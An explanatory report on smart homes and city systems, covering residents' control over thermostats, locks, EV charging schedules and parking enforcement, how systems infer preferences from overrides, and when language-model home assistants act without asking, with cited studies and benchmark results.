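# Smart Homes, Smart Cities and Residents' Control over Automated Decisions

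## What do connected homes and cities decide for residents, and what counts as control?

A smart home is a home where software controls networked devices such as thermostats, locks, lamps and car chargers, either from a device in the home or from a company's servers. A city system is software that runs or enforces a municipal service such as traffic signals, parking, street lighting or water. Both make small decisions that residents or city employees used to make, often in the name of the people affected.

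Most smart home products do less than the research definition describes. *Smart homes, control and energy management* (Hargreaves, Hauxwell-Baldwin and colleagues, 2015) quotes Cook's 2012 definition, in which software perceives the house and its residents through sensors, reasons about their state, and acts to achieve goals such as comfort, low consumption and safety. When the same team fitted out 20 houses in the English town of Loughborough, they found no single system that met their needs, so they installed two from different makers. Many people now operate smart home devices through a home assistant, software that carries out spoken or written requests. It is usually built on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots.

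### One ordinary day

In a household with a connected thermostat, an electronic lock and an electric car, the heating comes on at six on a weekday morning. The thermostat has a setpoint, the temperature somebody has set it to reach and hold, and a schedule for reaching it. A member of the household typed in the schedule, or the manufacturer's software inferred it from past mornings. The schedule serves whoever is at home and whoever pays for the fuel. Anyone who can reach the dial or open the app can usually cancel it, which is called an override, but some electricity companies' schemes block overrides for a time, which is called a lockout.

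On the way to work, the resident presses the button at a pedestrian crossing and waits. The button only requests a turn to cross. The city's traffic engineers set the signal timing, or chose the software that adjusts it, and the timing has to serve everyone at the junction, including bus passengers. Later, the resident's car stays too long in a parking bay, a camera reads the number plate, and software issues a fine. The city wrote the rule, and a contractor may have written the program. Enforcement helps other drivers find a space and brings in money for the city. The driver can dispute the fine but cannot stop it from being issued.

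The lock maker August sells a lock that can open the front door as the resident comes home. Its app sets a perimeter around the house, detects when the user has left it, and unlocks the door by Bluetooth once the user is back within 20 feet of the entrance. August wrote this rule for the convenience of the person carrying the phone. That person has to turn the feature on in the lock's settings, according to August's *How Does Auto-Unlock Work?*, and can turn it off there too. A housemate who dislikes the feature would have to raise it with that person.

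In Great Britain, an electric car plugged in at home at six on a weekday evening may not start charging until later. Under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, a home charger must normally come with preset charging hours that avoid the weekday peaks of 8 to 11 am and 4 to 10 pm. According to the government's guidance for sellers, *Regulations: electric vehicle smart charge points*, this is meant to help manage the extra demand for electricity from electric cars. The owner can accept, change or remove the hours at first use or later, and can override them on any evening unless doing so would endanger somebody. The charger must also be capable of demand response, which means cutting or shifting electricity use when the grid is short of power, either by the customer or by remote control.

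Of the five rules, only the heating schedule might have an author who lives in the house.

### How common these systems are

About 47 million of the 132.5 million occupied homes in the United States (36%) have a smart speaker, the usual household microphone for a home assistant, according to preliminary figures in the Energy Information Administration's *Electronics in U.S. homes, by climate region, 2024* (2026). Half of those households do not use the speaker to control any device. About 13.7 million use it for lighting, 12 million for a security system, cameras or locks, and 8.2 million (about 6% of all homes) for temperature. These figures exclude thermostats and locks that people control only from a phone.

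Eurostat's *Use of Internet of Things by individuals* (2025) reports that 70% of EU residents aged 16 to 74 used an internet-connected device in 2024, but televisions account for much of that. Only 14% used a connected home energy management system, 13% smart appliances and 12% connected home security. Among people who had never used any such device, 41% said they had no need of one, and only 8% mentioned privacy. Use can still grow quickly. Ireland's Central Statistics Office found that 30% of internet users had smart security devices at home in 2024, up from 17% two years earlier, in a category that includes smoke detectors and doorbells.

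Surveys of individual use probably understate how many people live under automated systems, since someone whose partner runs the smart thermostat may well say they don't use one. Household surveys also miss city systems such as traffic signals, because households don't adopt them.

### What residents gain

The best evidence of benefit comes from car charging, where a delay of a few hours makes no difference to a sleeping driver. In *AI in Charge*, Metcalfe, Schein and colleagues (2026) ran a large field experiment on a tariff under which software decides when the car charges. They randomised the financial incentives for joining to separate the tariff's effect from the habits of the people who choose it. Over more than a year, household peak demand fell by 42%, and all of that demand moved to cheaper and lower-carbon hours. Customers saved substantially and seldom overrode the schedule. Transport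 + Energy's *AI managed EV charging could save 650 on bills* (2025) identifies the tariff as Intelligent Octopus Go, from the British supplier Octopus Energy, and puts the possible saving at £650.

Results like these describe households that join. *If you build it they may not come*, a University of Chicago working paper, reports on an experiment that included every electric car in a Californian utility's territory. Few owners enrolled, even when the researchers offered high incentives. The average effect across all owners, whether or not they enrolled, was too small to detect, and the data ruled out even a modest effect. Automation can substantially benefit drivers who use it but still do little for the grid if most drivers decline.

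Comfort is harder to measure. One family in the Loughborough trial programmed four different bathroom temperatures between six in the morning and the evening for a visiting grandmother who liked it warm. Her son told Hargreaves and colleagues that controlling rooms separately had prevented a household argument about the heating. Even so, somebody turned up her bedroom radiator by hand shortly after nine one evening.

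### Four kinds of control

Researchers have meant different things by control. In the literature that Hargreaves and colleagues survey, engineers tend to assume that more control over more appliances is always better, while usability specialists treat control as work that good design should reduce. A third group asks who in the house gains or loses power when a device arrives. The survey also cites a 2006 study by Davidoff and colleagues, who observed that families wanted control of their lives, but the available products only let them control devices.

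A more practical way to compare systems is to ask what a resident can do. Setting the goal means telling the system what to achieve, such as 20 °C by seven o'clock. Approving an action means giving permission, which the system waits for before it acts. Overriding means cancelling or changing what the system has chosen. Leaving means ending the arrangement and still being able to open the door or charge the car.

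A resident can have one of these without the others, as with a car charger on Intelligent Octopus Go. The tariff provides cheap electricity for the whole house from 11:30 pm to 5:30 am, plus up to six hours a day of cheap car charging at times the companies pick. According to the charger maker Ohme, the driver enters a charge target and a "Ready by" time, and chooses whether to prioritize savings or the target. The driver therefore sets the goal, but the time must fall between 4 and 11 am, so a nurse who leaves for a night shift at 8 pm can't set the car to be ready by then.

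Octopus and Ohme then build the schedule. Ohme's instructions are for the driver to plug in and check that the session has begun. They include no step for accepting or refusing the hours, so the driver has no power of approval. The driver can override the schedule with "Max charge", which fills the battery as soon as possible, but always at the peak rate, even at two in the morning when the rest of the house is on the cheap rate. The British regulations require that an owner be able to override demand response, but they don't limit what the override may cost.

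*The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* make leaving easier by requiring chargers to keep their smart functions when the owner changes electricity supplier, and to keep charging cars when the network connection drops. Drivers give up more if they leave only partly. A driver who would rather have Octopus schedule charging through the car itself must disconnect the charger from its Ohme account, and loses the app along with its security settings and charging history.

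The companies can also change the terms. In May 2026 Octopus Energy's *Intelligent Octopus Go* (2026) announced the six-hour limit on cheap charging, reasoning that over 80% of sessions take less time than that. Charging beyond six hours now costs the standard rate. For Ohme customers, the default is to put the charge target first and pay the higher rate for any excess, so a driver who wants to stay under the limit has to find the setting and change it. If the 80% figure is right, most drivers will never notice. But the goal a driver entered in April could produce a different bill after the change, even if the driver did nothing.

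Residents have almost none of the four kinds of control over the parking camera. They can influence its goal only through elections, if at all, and they can leave the system only by parking somewhere else.

### From suggestion to silence

Systems also differ in how much they do before a person finds out. A four-step scale is enough for most household and city cases.

| The system | Example | The resident's part |
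|---|---|---|
| suggests | An app proposes a lower setpoint at night | Nothing changes until the resident changes it |
| asks | A home assistant requests a yes before it unlocks the door | The resident approves or refuses each time |
| acts and reports | Ohme's app shows a "Smart charging" banner during a session | The resident can object once the action is under way |
| acts silently | A charger waits a few random minutes before it starts | The resident has to notice first |

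The British charger rules require chargers to delay each start by a random interval of up to ten minutes, so that thousands of them don't switch on in the same second. A remote signal can raise that maximum to thirty minutes. The owner has a right to cancel the delay, but the regulation on delays does not require the charger to announce it, and an owner who thinks the charger is just slow to start is unlikely to cancel.

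The same device can give different people different levels of control. A retired engineer in the Loughborough trial had programmed his radiators himself and could look up their settings whenever he liked. For his pregnant daughter, who visited while he was out, the heating acted without informing her. She left him a note: "Please put the heating on because I'm freezing!" Hargreaves and colleagues think she either did not know she could override it manually or did not like to interfere.

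### Who has a say

The engineer in that house was the account holder, the person whose login controls the devices. Other members of the household have only as much control as the account holder or the hardware allows. *Smart Home Technologies* (2024), a book chapter on private homes and co-living, argues that people accept extra surveillance in exchange for convenience, and that this exchange disempowers residents who take no active part in running the system. This is a philosophical argument, not a measured result, but the note on the freezing afternoon is consistent with it.

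In rented homes the landlord may choose the system. Tenants in San Francisco sued the landlord Equity Residential and the technology firm SmartRent in December 2025. Daily Journal's *Tenants sue Equity Residential, SmartRent over alleged 'surveillance' inside homes* (2025) reports their allegations that the devices log their comings and goings and track their temperature settings without meaningful consent. One plaintiff had lived in his flat for almost six years when the digital lock arrived, according to San Francisco Tenants Union's *ACLU Sues San Francisco Landlords over AI-Powered Surveillance in Tenants' Homes*. Tenants in New York City won a concession in a 2019 settlement, which required a landlord who wanted smart locks to offer physical keys as well, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The British regulations let a charger's owner set its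 default hours, and in a rented house that owner may be the landlord.

The device maker decides which choices appear on the screen. For example, BMW, Mini and Polestar drivers on the Octopus tariff cannot set their car's app to stop charging at six hours, so Octopus Energy sends them a warning and they must lower the battery target by hand. The electricity company sets the price and often the timing. The city controls the street outside, where it must weigh one resident's wait against everyone else's.

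All of these parties can sincerely say that the system works in the user's interest. In the charging experiment, the same shift in hours saved the customer money and relieved the grid. At other times, the parties' interests conflict. The person who pays the bill, the grandmother who feels the cold and the electricity company that would like less demand at six o'clock can each want a different temperature setpoint. Even a single driver can want both a full battery and a low bill, which is why Ohme's app has drivers choose which comes first.

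Behaviour also does not settle what the user wants. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues, 2026), a review of 541 studies on residential heating, points out that the same override may mean that the software predicted badly, that two people compromised, that someone is looking after a frail relative, or that the household cannot afford the schedule. Low consumption may likewise come from an efficient house or from one that is too cold to be healthy, and a maker who judges a system only by the energy it saves would count both as successes.

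## How does a home system work out what residents want?

A heating controller usually has a temperature reading, a clock, perhaps a motion sensor, and a record of the buttons people have pressed. It must use these to choose a temperature for seven o'clock tomorrow morning. Designers can write rules in advance, have software learn a schedule from residents' past adjustments, or have it use a forecast to find the cheapest acceptable plan. Many products combine these methods.

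### Rules and schedules

A conventional thermostat turns the heating on when the room temperature falls below the setpoint and off when it rises above it. The other rules in a rule-based system determine when the setpoint changes. *The Neurothermostat*, a 1996 paper by Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier, compared a new controller with three common rules. The constant rule kept the setpoint at 22.5 °C day and night. The occupancy rule set it to 22.5 °C when somebody was home and 18 °C when the house was empty. The setback rule lowered it to 18 °C half an hour before the resident's average departure time for that day of the week and raised it to 22.5 °C half an hour before the average return time.

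Residents who know the rule can predict what the heating will do on a given day, and they know which number to change if they dislike the result. But a rule suits only the kinds of days its author had in mind. The setback rule heats an empty house when somebody works late, and keeps the house at 18 °C when a child is home with a fever. The occupancy rule avoids both problems, but it starts heating only after people have walked into a cold house.

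Somebody also has to write the rules. In *The Neural Network House*, Mozer gave this as one of the main reasons home automation had never become popular, since people who did not want to program a video recorder were unlikely to program a whole house. He proposed instead a home that programs itself by observing its residents. He tried this in his own house, the Adaptive House, which he and his colleagues fitted with more than 75 sensors and with controls for heating, hot water, lighting and ventilation.

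### Learning from past adjustments

The idea reached the American mass market in October 2011 with the Nest thermostat, which cost $249. Its Auto-Schedule feature recorded the temperatures people chose, produced a first schedule after about a week, and kept revising it. Auto-Away switched to an energy-saving temperature if the thermostat's motion sensor detected nobody for about two hours.

Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had bought the first version of the Nest, and ten households also kept a diary for three weeks. Most participants were affluent and technically skilled, so they had a better chance than most people of mastering the device. They liked it overall, largely because of its screen and phone app, but their views of its learning were more mixed. Nine said the Nest remembered their settings well enough,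 and many of these kept regular hours. Eight found that the learning worked badly.

One man lowered the temperature while his pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, was visiting. His Nest thermostat made the lower temperature part of the daily schedule. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he told the researchers. The thermostat had recorded his adjustment correctly, but it had no record of why he made it or that the visit would end.

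Another participant was working at home when the house warmed to about 80 °F (27 °C), because he had moved so little that Auto-Away registered the house as empty. He turned the feature off, but still walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours in case it needed to detect him. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house, and he regretted turning Auto-Away off. In four of the ten diary households, Auto-Away also made the opposite error, sometimes failing to start when everybody was out.

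Participants also had trouble finding out what their corrections did. One suspected that he had taught the Nest never to switch to Away by pressing the "still here" button too often, but months later he decided that the thermostat was in a bad spot. Another wiped a chaotic schedule and limited himself to three adjustments a day so that the Nest would learn something sensible. Later he deleted some temporary changes from his schedule, after which the learning seemed to stop, and he assumed it was his fault. When people limit their adjustments as he did, the log no longer shows simply when they felt hot or cold.

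Kelsven and Weber describe a solid body of evaluations showing consistent energy savings from smart thermostats in *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall*, but they add that much of this research ignores how people interact with the devices.

Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues (2016), in *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?*, compared thermostats that learn a schedule with software that uses the same kind of data only to suggest one. They put Nest thermostats in 36 homes over a summer. One group programmed the thermostat by hand and another used its automatic features. A third group also programmed by hand, but received an email with three alternative schedules, based on the hours when sensors had detected nobody home. Each schedule came with an estimated saving (5%, 7% or 10%) and a warning about comfort, and nothing changed until the resident clicked. This group saved 4.7% more energy than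 the manual group and 12.4% more than the automatic one, so manual programming also saved more than automation. The numbers are small, and eight of the 13 homes that received suggestions adopted one. Still, the software's estimate of when people were out was useful even though residents made the final decision.

### Optimising against a forecast

An optimiser chooses a heating plan by comparing predicted outcomes, whereas a learned schedule repeats what people did before. Engineers call the optimiser's method model predictive control. It starts from a forecast of the weather, electricity prices and, in some versions, who will be home. A thermal model of the building then predicts the indoor temperature under each possible heating plan. The software adds up the cost of every plan, carries out the first step of the cheapest one, and repeats the calculation a few minutes later with fresh readings.

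To rank the plans, the software needs a single score that covers both money and comfort. In a common form, it looks for the plan that will

minimise Σₜ [ pₜ × Eₜ + w × (Tₜ − T₀)² ]

where

- t is the time step, here one hour, and Σₜ means adding up over all the hours in the forecast;
- pₜ is the price of electricity in that hour, in dollars per kilowatt-hour (kWh);
- Eₜ is the energy the heating uses in that hour, in kWh;
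- Tₜ is the indoor temperature in that hour;
- T₀ is the temperature the resident prefers;
- w is the weight, the number of dollars at which the system values one hour spent one degree away from T₀.

Squaring the difference makes two degrees count four times as much as one, and makes too warm count the same as too cold.

Suppose that electricity costs $0.40 per kWh in a peak hour, and that letting the room drift 2 degrees below the preferred temperature for that hour saves 1 kWh. The saving is $0.40. The discomfort term is w × 2², or 4w. The system therefore lets the room drift whenever 4w is less than $0.40, which is whenever w is below 0.10. (The example leaves out the energy needed to warm the room again afterwards.)

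A real controller can also choose a smaller drift. If each degree saves half a kWh, a drift of d degrees saves 0.20d dollars and carries a penalty of wd². The saving minus the penalty is greatest when d = 0.10/w.

| Weight w | Discomfort cost of a 2-degree drift | Choice between 0 and 2 degrees | Best drift if any size is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $0.20 | Drift | 2 degrees |
| 0.10 | $0.40 | Tie | 1 degree |
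| 0.20 | $0.80 | Hold | Half a degree |

The house, the weather and the tariff are the same in every row, so whoever sets w chooses between the outcomes. A better forecast only helps the software carry out that choice more exactly. A resident who enters 21 °C has set T₀ and may think the system will hold that temperature, but it will depart from 21 °C whenever the price is high enough, given the value of w that somebody else picked.

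### Where the weight comes from

Mozer and colleagues needed such a weight for the Adaptive House, and derived it from wages. They estimated how many hours of work a person would lose by spending a day in a home 5 °C colder than desired, and multiplied this by the person's hourly pay. At $28 an hour and a loss of one to three hours, the cost of a cold day, which they called misery, was between $28 and $84. They counted no misery when the house was empty or within one degree of the setpoint. The method is explicit, but it gives twice as much weight to the comfort of someone who earns twice as much, and none to that of a pensioner or child with no wages.

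They tested the controller in simulation, using eight months of one resident's real comings and goings. The daily cost combined energy and misery because, as the paper points out, anyone interested only in lower energy costs could "simply shut off the furnace". The controller had the lowest cost in both cases, $6.77 with a loss of one hour and $7.05 with a loss of three. Of the ordinary rules, the occupancy rule was cheaper than the constant temperature with a loss of one hour, at $7.49 against $7.85, but more expensive with a loss of three, when it rose to $8.66.

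Thirty years later, engineers still often pick the number themselves. *Neural Parameter Estimation of RC Thermal Building Models for Model Predictive Control* (2026) sets the comfort weight high on the principle that nobody should trade comfort for energy savings, and acknowledges that choosing weights is "inherently heuristic". The principle is reasonable for a laboratory comparison, but a household that is behind on its bills might prefer to give up some comfort to save energy.

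Giving residents a dial for w would not solve the problem, because they could not tell what each setting would do. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, point out that the same weight produces different amounts of discomfort in different weather, buildings and heating systems. They replace the weight with a budget. The resident sets a temperature range and the average amount, in kelvin-hours, by which the home may stray outside it. One degree outside the range for one hour uses one kelvin-hour. The controller widens the range to save energy while the home is under budget and narrows it when the home goes over.

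In a simulated building, one setting of the budget cut energy use by 31.9% and time-weighted discomfort by 36.2% compared with the standard controller. In three six-day tests in an occupied home with a heat pump, discomfort stayed close to the budget or below it. The budget is the most direct way yet for a resident to say how much discomfort is acceptable, but it limits only the average, so a home can stay within it and still be uncomfortable for an evening. One of the paper's settings allows a mean departure of 0.08 degrees, which over six days would allow nearly six hours at two degrees too cold. A separate limit on how far the controller may widen the range, one degree in the paper's example, makes this less likely.

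### What an override reveals

Most systems have to infer T₀ and w from behaviour. *Bayesian Learning of Consumer Preferences for Residential Demand Response* (2017) presents this as a convenience, since the household doesn't have to fill in questionnaires. In the worked example, if the system lets the room drift 2 degrees to save $0.40 and the resident turns the heating back up, she apparently values her comfort at more than $0.40, so w must be above 0.10. If she leaves it alone, w must be below 0.10. Repeating this at other prices and temperatures narrows the range.

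The inference is valid only if she felt the cold, knew roughly what the warmth would cost, and changed the setting for that reason. Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, studied records donated by owners of about 27,000 ecobee thermostats. They concentrated on some 1,400 homes with a single occupant, so that they didn't have to work out who had made each change. These residents changed the temperature by hand 0.9 times a day on average. Larger corrections came sooner, which fits the idea that discomfort drives overrides. A change of 2 °F typically followed about half an hour after the previous change in setpoint, and one of 8 °F after only 15 minutes.

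Other results from the same data fit it less well. Only about 60% of the manual changes increased energy use. Many of the others were probably made to save money or because the resident was going to bed. More than half of all the manual changes replaced a setting that the resident had chosen earlier, and had nothing to do with the automation. Kane and Sharma suspect that some residents turn the dial too far because they believe a higher setting heats the room faster, and then have to turn it back. Software that counted every manual change as a complaint about its schedule would be wrong more than half the time.

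Researchers sometimes deal with such ambiguity by narrowing the data. *CityLearn v2* (2024), a simulator for managing energy across groups of buildings, models overrides using data only from homes where people tended to raise the setpoint when the room was colder. This gives a cleaner model of how people react to temperature, but it leaves out homes where overrides mostly have other causes, such as the bill or a visitor.

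### Why silence is weak evidence of consent

Leaving the thermostat alone is even harder to interpret, yet designers often count it as success. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (2025) treats a low number of manual overrides as a sign that its system has learned what occupants want. Kane and Sharma found that people rarely overrode the ecobee's "smart" features and suggested that people might trust these features more, but added that the features may have acted too rarely to be noticeable.

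To override the system, a resident has to be awake, notice the change, realise that the system caused it, and know how to reverse it. She also needs a working dial or access to the app, which a partner or landlord may hold, and has to think the extra warmth is worth the money. If any of these conditions isn't met, the log looks the same as if she were content. One woman told Yang and Newman that she found her old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer rather than change the air conditioning, and the thermostat's record would have looked like that of a satisfied user.

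The lack of an override can be weak evidence that a resident is comfortable. Suppose a bedroom is too cold on 30 nights out of 100, and the resident, who is usually asleep, overrides the system on only three of them. Of the 97 nights without an override, 27 were too cold. That is about 28%, barely less than the 30% for all nights. If the same person were awake and turned up the heating on 27 of the cold nights, only three of the remaining 73 nights would have been too cold, or about 4%. How strongly the lack of an override suggests comfort therefore depends on how likely an uncomfortable resident was to act, which the thermostat does not record.

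When people don't object to an automated decision, that is stronger evidence that it suits them if they can see the result and easily respond. Drivers in the British charging experiment were asleep during most of what the software did, but each morning they could see whether the car was ready. Their low rate of overrides over a year is therefore fairly good evidence that the charging suited them.

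A system can also ask residents what they want. Wang, Shi and Jones (2025), in *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, designed a controller that asks the occupant each day whether today was better than yesterday. They reason that people compare two experiences more reliably than they score one. The software uses the answers to adjust the minimum daytime temperature and the price above which it falls back to a cooler one. Over two simulated months, this raised the occupant's satisfaction score by up to 23%. However, the simulated occupants were formulas, one based only on cost and the other only on comfort. Real people care about both, and may soon stop answering the daily question.

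### The review of 541 heating studies

Ambiguous overrides are a central subject of the September 2026 review by Korus-Du and colleagues. They began with 9,593 English-language records on heating in homes and other buildings, and narrowed these to 735 on automated or sensor-based systems. They read 316 studies in full and kept 286. They found another 255 through reference lists, almost half of the final 541, and acknowledge that following citations may have biased the selection. They coded each study by discipline, method and findings, and grouped the codes into themes. This method can show what engineers notice and sociologists miss, or the reverse, but it does not measure how common or serious any problem is.

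The review identifies four tensions: between what sensors measure and what residents experience, between personalisation and household negotiation, between efficiency and health, and between automation and agency. Personalisation does not replace negotiation because correctly predicting one person's preference cannot settle whose preference should govern a shared room. Efficiency can conflict with health because lower thermostat settings save energy but can leave frail people cold or a badly insulated house damp.

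Sensor readings can differ from what residents feel even when every sensor works. A room thermostat normally measures air temperature, but comfort also depends on heat radiating to and from nearby surfaces, air movement, humidity, clothing and activity. Somebody sitting still beside a cold window may feel chilled at 21 °C even if the thermostat on the opposite wall is accurate. Wearable devices do not yet solve this problem, since many measure skin temperature at a single point, which may not represent the whole body.

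Software can spare residents routine adjustments and start the heating early enough in a building that warms slowly, but residents have to set it up, correct it and find out why it has failed. They can lose influence over their own heating, even if nobody intended this, because they cannot see why the system acted or how to change it. The remedies proposed in the review include explanations, shared permissions, a working override and a clear way to get the system repaired.

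The review describes an override as a "diagnostic channel", a sign that something has gone wrong between the sensor and the resident. Suppose a resident turns the heating up by two degrees at seven o'clock on three evenings in a row. A learning thermostat would add two degrees to the schedule. If the room was at 18 °C when the schedule called for 20 °C, the radiator may be faulty, and a higher setpoint won't fix it. If the room was at 20 °C, the resident may be ill or sitting by the window, or the system may have the wrong preferred temperature. Korus-Du and colleagues argue that to tell these causes apart, researchers need the override log alongside the indoor conditions, the building's response, the system's reason for acting, the household's circumstances and finances, and the residents' own accounts. Few studies collect all of this, and many test only one part of the process, such as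 the accuracy of a sensor or the savings in a simulation.

### What better sensing and models can repair

Some of these failures are technical, and better equipment would fix them. According to a study that Kane and Sharma cite, when someone is home, motion sensors like those in these thermostats detect them only 33% of the time, although the sensors rarely report somebody who isn't there. More sensors, or different ones, would have spared the man in the 80-degree house his hourly walks. A better thermal model can learn that a house takes two hours to warm up, and a radiant temperature sensor can detect the cold window.

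Yang and Newman argue that even with more data and better models, a system will not be able to work out everything residents want, because some behaviour is unpredictable, some routines are unstable and some events are too rare to form a pattern. Their evidence comes from a thermostat with very few inputs, and a current system could do better. It might detect a guest, for example, but that would not show whether the hosts wanted a cooler house for her sake, or would want one for the next guest.

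They suggest letting residents flag an adjustment as an exception, so that the software leaves it out of the schedule. This would be simple to build, but people do not always know at the time whether a change is exceptional. A home assistant could also record the reason when the resident gives one.

No sensor can measure the weight w, which expresses how much a person's discomfort is worth in money. Past behaviour shows only what residents accepted in their circumstances at the time. If a family keeps its home at 16 °C because it cannot afford more heating, its data will look like that of people who hardly mind the cold. An optimiser fitted to that data would use a low w and keep the house cold, even after the family's income rose, until somebody overrode it.

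## When should a home assistant act, and when should it ask?

Older voice assistants needed a command more like "turn on the living room fan". A home assistant built on a large language model can work from a complaint like "it feels stuffy in here", which names no device or setting, but it has to decide whether it has understood the resident well enough to act.

### From "it feels stuffy" to a device command

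*SMH-Bench* (2026), a home-assistant test led by the Chinese appliance maker Midea, describes a typical arrangement. The software lists the rooms and their devices. Each device has attributes, such as a fan's current speed, and services, which are operations a program can request, such as setting that speed. The language model receives the resident's words, the recent conversation and any stored preferences. It can look up attributes and request services, but only those the devices offer.

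Suppose the resident is in the living room. The assistant looks up the devices there and finds a closed motorised window, an air conditioner that is off, and a sensor reading of 24 °C and 70% humidity. It then infers what she wants. "Stuffy" could mean hot, damp or short of fresh air, and at these readings damp air is a reasonable guess. It chooses a service, such as the air conditioner's drying mode, and fills in the settings. The home's software checks whether the device exists and the settings are within range, then carries out the command or rejects it. The assistant then reads the air conditioner's state again to check that the command worked.

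This last check shows only that the air conditioner is in drying mode. The resident may have wanted the window open.

Assistants also make cruder mistakes. In one test, SAGE, an earlier research system, was told to turn the store room's dehumidifiers down to zero in a simulated home whose store room had none. It turned down the ones in the study, as Jin, Ni and colleagues report in *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (2026). In their own system, a language model first judges whether the request is possible. A fixed program then checks that each command refers to an existing room, a device in that room and an action the device can perform. If a single request covers the bedroom lamp, a nonexistent kitchen dehumidifier and the front door lock, the system turns on the lamp, locks the door and reports that it found no dehumidifier.

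With a small language model, the checks raised the share of single impossible requests that the system rejected from 14% to 87%. But the system carried out only 50% of single valid requests correctly with the checks, compared with 67% without them. The checks also cannot catch a command that is possible but unwanted, such as unlocking the right door at the wrong time.

### What Alexa and Gemini do unprompted

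Amazon's Alexa has looked for household habits since 2018. It might notice that somebody usually lowers the thermostat before bed, and offer to do it. Amazon called these guesses "hunches", and at first Alexa asked permission before acting on one. In 2021 Amazon added an option to let Alexa act without asking. According to techyes' *Amazon alexa update proactive hunches guard plus subscription*, customers had to turn on automatic actions in the app and could switch them off for individual devices. A customer who chose automatic actions would learn of a bad guess only after Alexa had acted on it.

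The two large American suppliers, Amazon and Google, now advertise their assistants' initiative. Amazon calls Alexa+, the language-model version of Alexa, its "most proactive AI assistant yet". Google's *Empowering service providers and hardware partners with Gemini for Home* describes moving toward "a home that acts proactively on your behalf".

Many home assistant features act without anyone's approval at the time because they follow an instruction somebody gave earlier. Gemini can start a routine when a camera detects a particular event, such as a package arriving, but the user has to set up the routine first, according to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations*. Amazon says Alexa+ customers can create routines entirely by voice, combining lights, music and a weather report.

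Other features leave more decisions to the assistant. Engadget's *Alexa+ at Amazon's 2025 event* (2025) describes Alexa+ Greetings, planned for Ring doorbells from December 2025. The assistant greets friends and relatives it recognises, asks strangers why they have come, and tells couriers where to leave a package. A resident who turns this on agrees to the service but does not approve what the assistant says to each visitor. Alexa+ can also complete a purchase as soon as a price drops, according to Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ can now shop for you*.

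Home assistants can take a growing range of actions. In July 2026 Amazon released a toolkit that lets device makers connect functions Alexa+ could not previously control, so that customers "will only need to describe what they want" (Amazon, 2026). Google asks for consent once for the whole home. After somebody opts in, Gemini for Home works on every eligible device, including those the household adds later, and everyone in the home can use it, according to Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features*. However, only administrators aged 18 and over can use Ask Home, a search bar in Google's app, for anything beyond a quick search, according to Google's *Learn more about Ask Home*.

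Google's *Gemini for Home* gives the example of someone upstairs who says she is about to cook and asks for the lights by the stove. Gemini turns on the kitchen lights downstairs. If it turns on the wrong lights, she has to ask again. A wrong guess about a door lock or a purchase could do her much more harm.

### A rule for acting without asking

A simple comparison of expected costs captures this difference. The assistant should act without asking only if

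p × L < c

where

- p is the probability that the action is wrong;
- L is the loss if it is wrong, in dollars;
- c is the cost of interrupting the resident to ask, in dollars.

Suppose a resident would pay 10 cents to avoid a short question, and 20 cents to avoid having to correct the assistant when it turns on the wrong lamp. Suppose also that unlocking the front door at the wrong moment leads to a $5,000 theft one time in 50 and otherwise does no harm. The average loss from a wrong unlocking is then $100.

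| Chance that the action is wrong | Expected loss, lamp | Expected loss, front door |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $0.03 | $15.00 |
| 1% | $0.002 | $1.00 |
| 0.1% | $0.0002 | $0.10 |

For the lamp, the expected loss is below the 10-cent cost of asking in every row, so the assistant should turn it on without asking. Even if the assistant were wrong almost half the time, asking would not be worthwhile. For the door, an assistant that is right 99 times out of 100 should still ask, because the expected loss is ten times the cost of asking. The two are equal only when it is right 999 times out of 1,000. The dollar amounts are invented, but any similar gap between the two losses gives the same result. As models improve, the assistant will become more useful at the door long before it should stop asking.

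The loss from a mistake depends on the action as well as the device. Locking a door by mistake might strand somebody in the garden, which is usually less serious than leaving the house open. The cost of asking also varies. Avoiding a question at three in the morning might be worth $5. With a 1% chance of error, the assistant would then unlock the door without asking under the inequality, which would be absurd if nobody needed to come in. The rule therefore applies only when the action is worth taking, and doing nothing must remain an option.

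People also differ in how much they mind questions. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant on simulated users and then adapted it to individuals using their feedback. Their 34 human participants reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted over several sessions. The preferences it handles include how much control a person wants to keep, such as a rule that it always ask before a purchase over $50. A home assistant could also try to estimate these preferences from overrides, though overrides are as ambiguous here as they are for thermostats.

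### How often assistants are wrong

To apply the rule, an assistant needs a realistic estimate of p for each request. Tests in simulated homes show how much p varies between kinds of request. *SMH-Bench*, published in June 2026, contains 1,100 tasks. Its small homes have five or six devices on average, and its largest has 31 rooms and 135 devices. An assistant succeeds at a control task only if the right devices end in the right state and nothing else changes. For unclear requests, another language model judges whether the assistant was right to ask for clarification. Human reviewers agreed with this judge in 98% of 200 sampled cases.

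The researchers tested 13 models from late 2025 and early 2026. These are the success rates of the strongest model from each of three American companies when the model had to look up the state of the home itself.

| Kind of task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple command | 94.0% | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| Several devices or conditions | 84.4% | 81.2% | 78.0% |
| Ambiguous request | 92.0% | 91.3% | 84.7% |
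| Scheduled automation | 64.0% | 68.7% | 49.3% |
| All seven kinds of task | 85.2% | 84.1% | 79.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average of any model, at 85.2%. More capable models have appeared since and would probably score higher, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the totals.

Ambiguous requests were easier than they sound when the model could investigate. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on them fell from 91.3% to 61.3% when it had to answer in one pass from a summary of the home. Looking up the humidity before responding to "it feels stuffy" can therefore prevent a mistake without the assistant having to ask a question.

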